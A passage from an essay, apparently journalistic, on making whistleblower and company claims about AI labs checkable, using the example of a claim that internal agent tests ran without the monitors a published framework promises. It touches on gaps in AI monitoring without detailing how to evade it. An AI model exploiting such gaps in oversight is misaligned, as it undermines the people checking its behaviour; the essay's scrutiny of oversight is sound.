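"In its published framework, the company promises a monitor for every test. Between January and June, at least a quarter of the internal agent tests I could see ran without one. I saw this in the test records, which still exist."

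This statement gives a period, a number, a rule and a way to check, and it separates what she saw from what she may suspect about the rest of the company. It doesn't describe the model or explain how to evade a monitor. The six-month window and the rough fraction also make her harder to identify, although few people may have had access to those records. If very few did, she could give the journalist the details privately and publish only that an independent expert has seen them.

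A good test is to ask Coxon what record would prove her wrong. If she can name one, the company can easily clear itself by producing it, and a refusal to do so becomes more informative. Her remark about code could become a question that OpenAI and Anthropic should be able to answer from their own records: what share of last month's code changes did a person read before they took effect? The figure would reveal nothing about how their models work.

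Companies' accusations need the same treatment. OpenAI says the three researchers it dismissed in October 2026 mishandled sensitive information. Joshua Achiam, who had left his post as OpenAI's chief futurist in July, accepted that safety researchers shouldn't be free to disclose any technical secret they like, but said the type of information mattered a great deal. OpenAI could say, without revealing the information, whether it was model weights, design details, records of the Hugging Face attack or somebody's private email, and whether it went to a journalist, a competitor or an evaluator the company had invited in.
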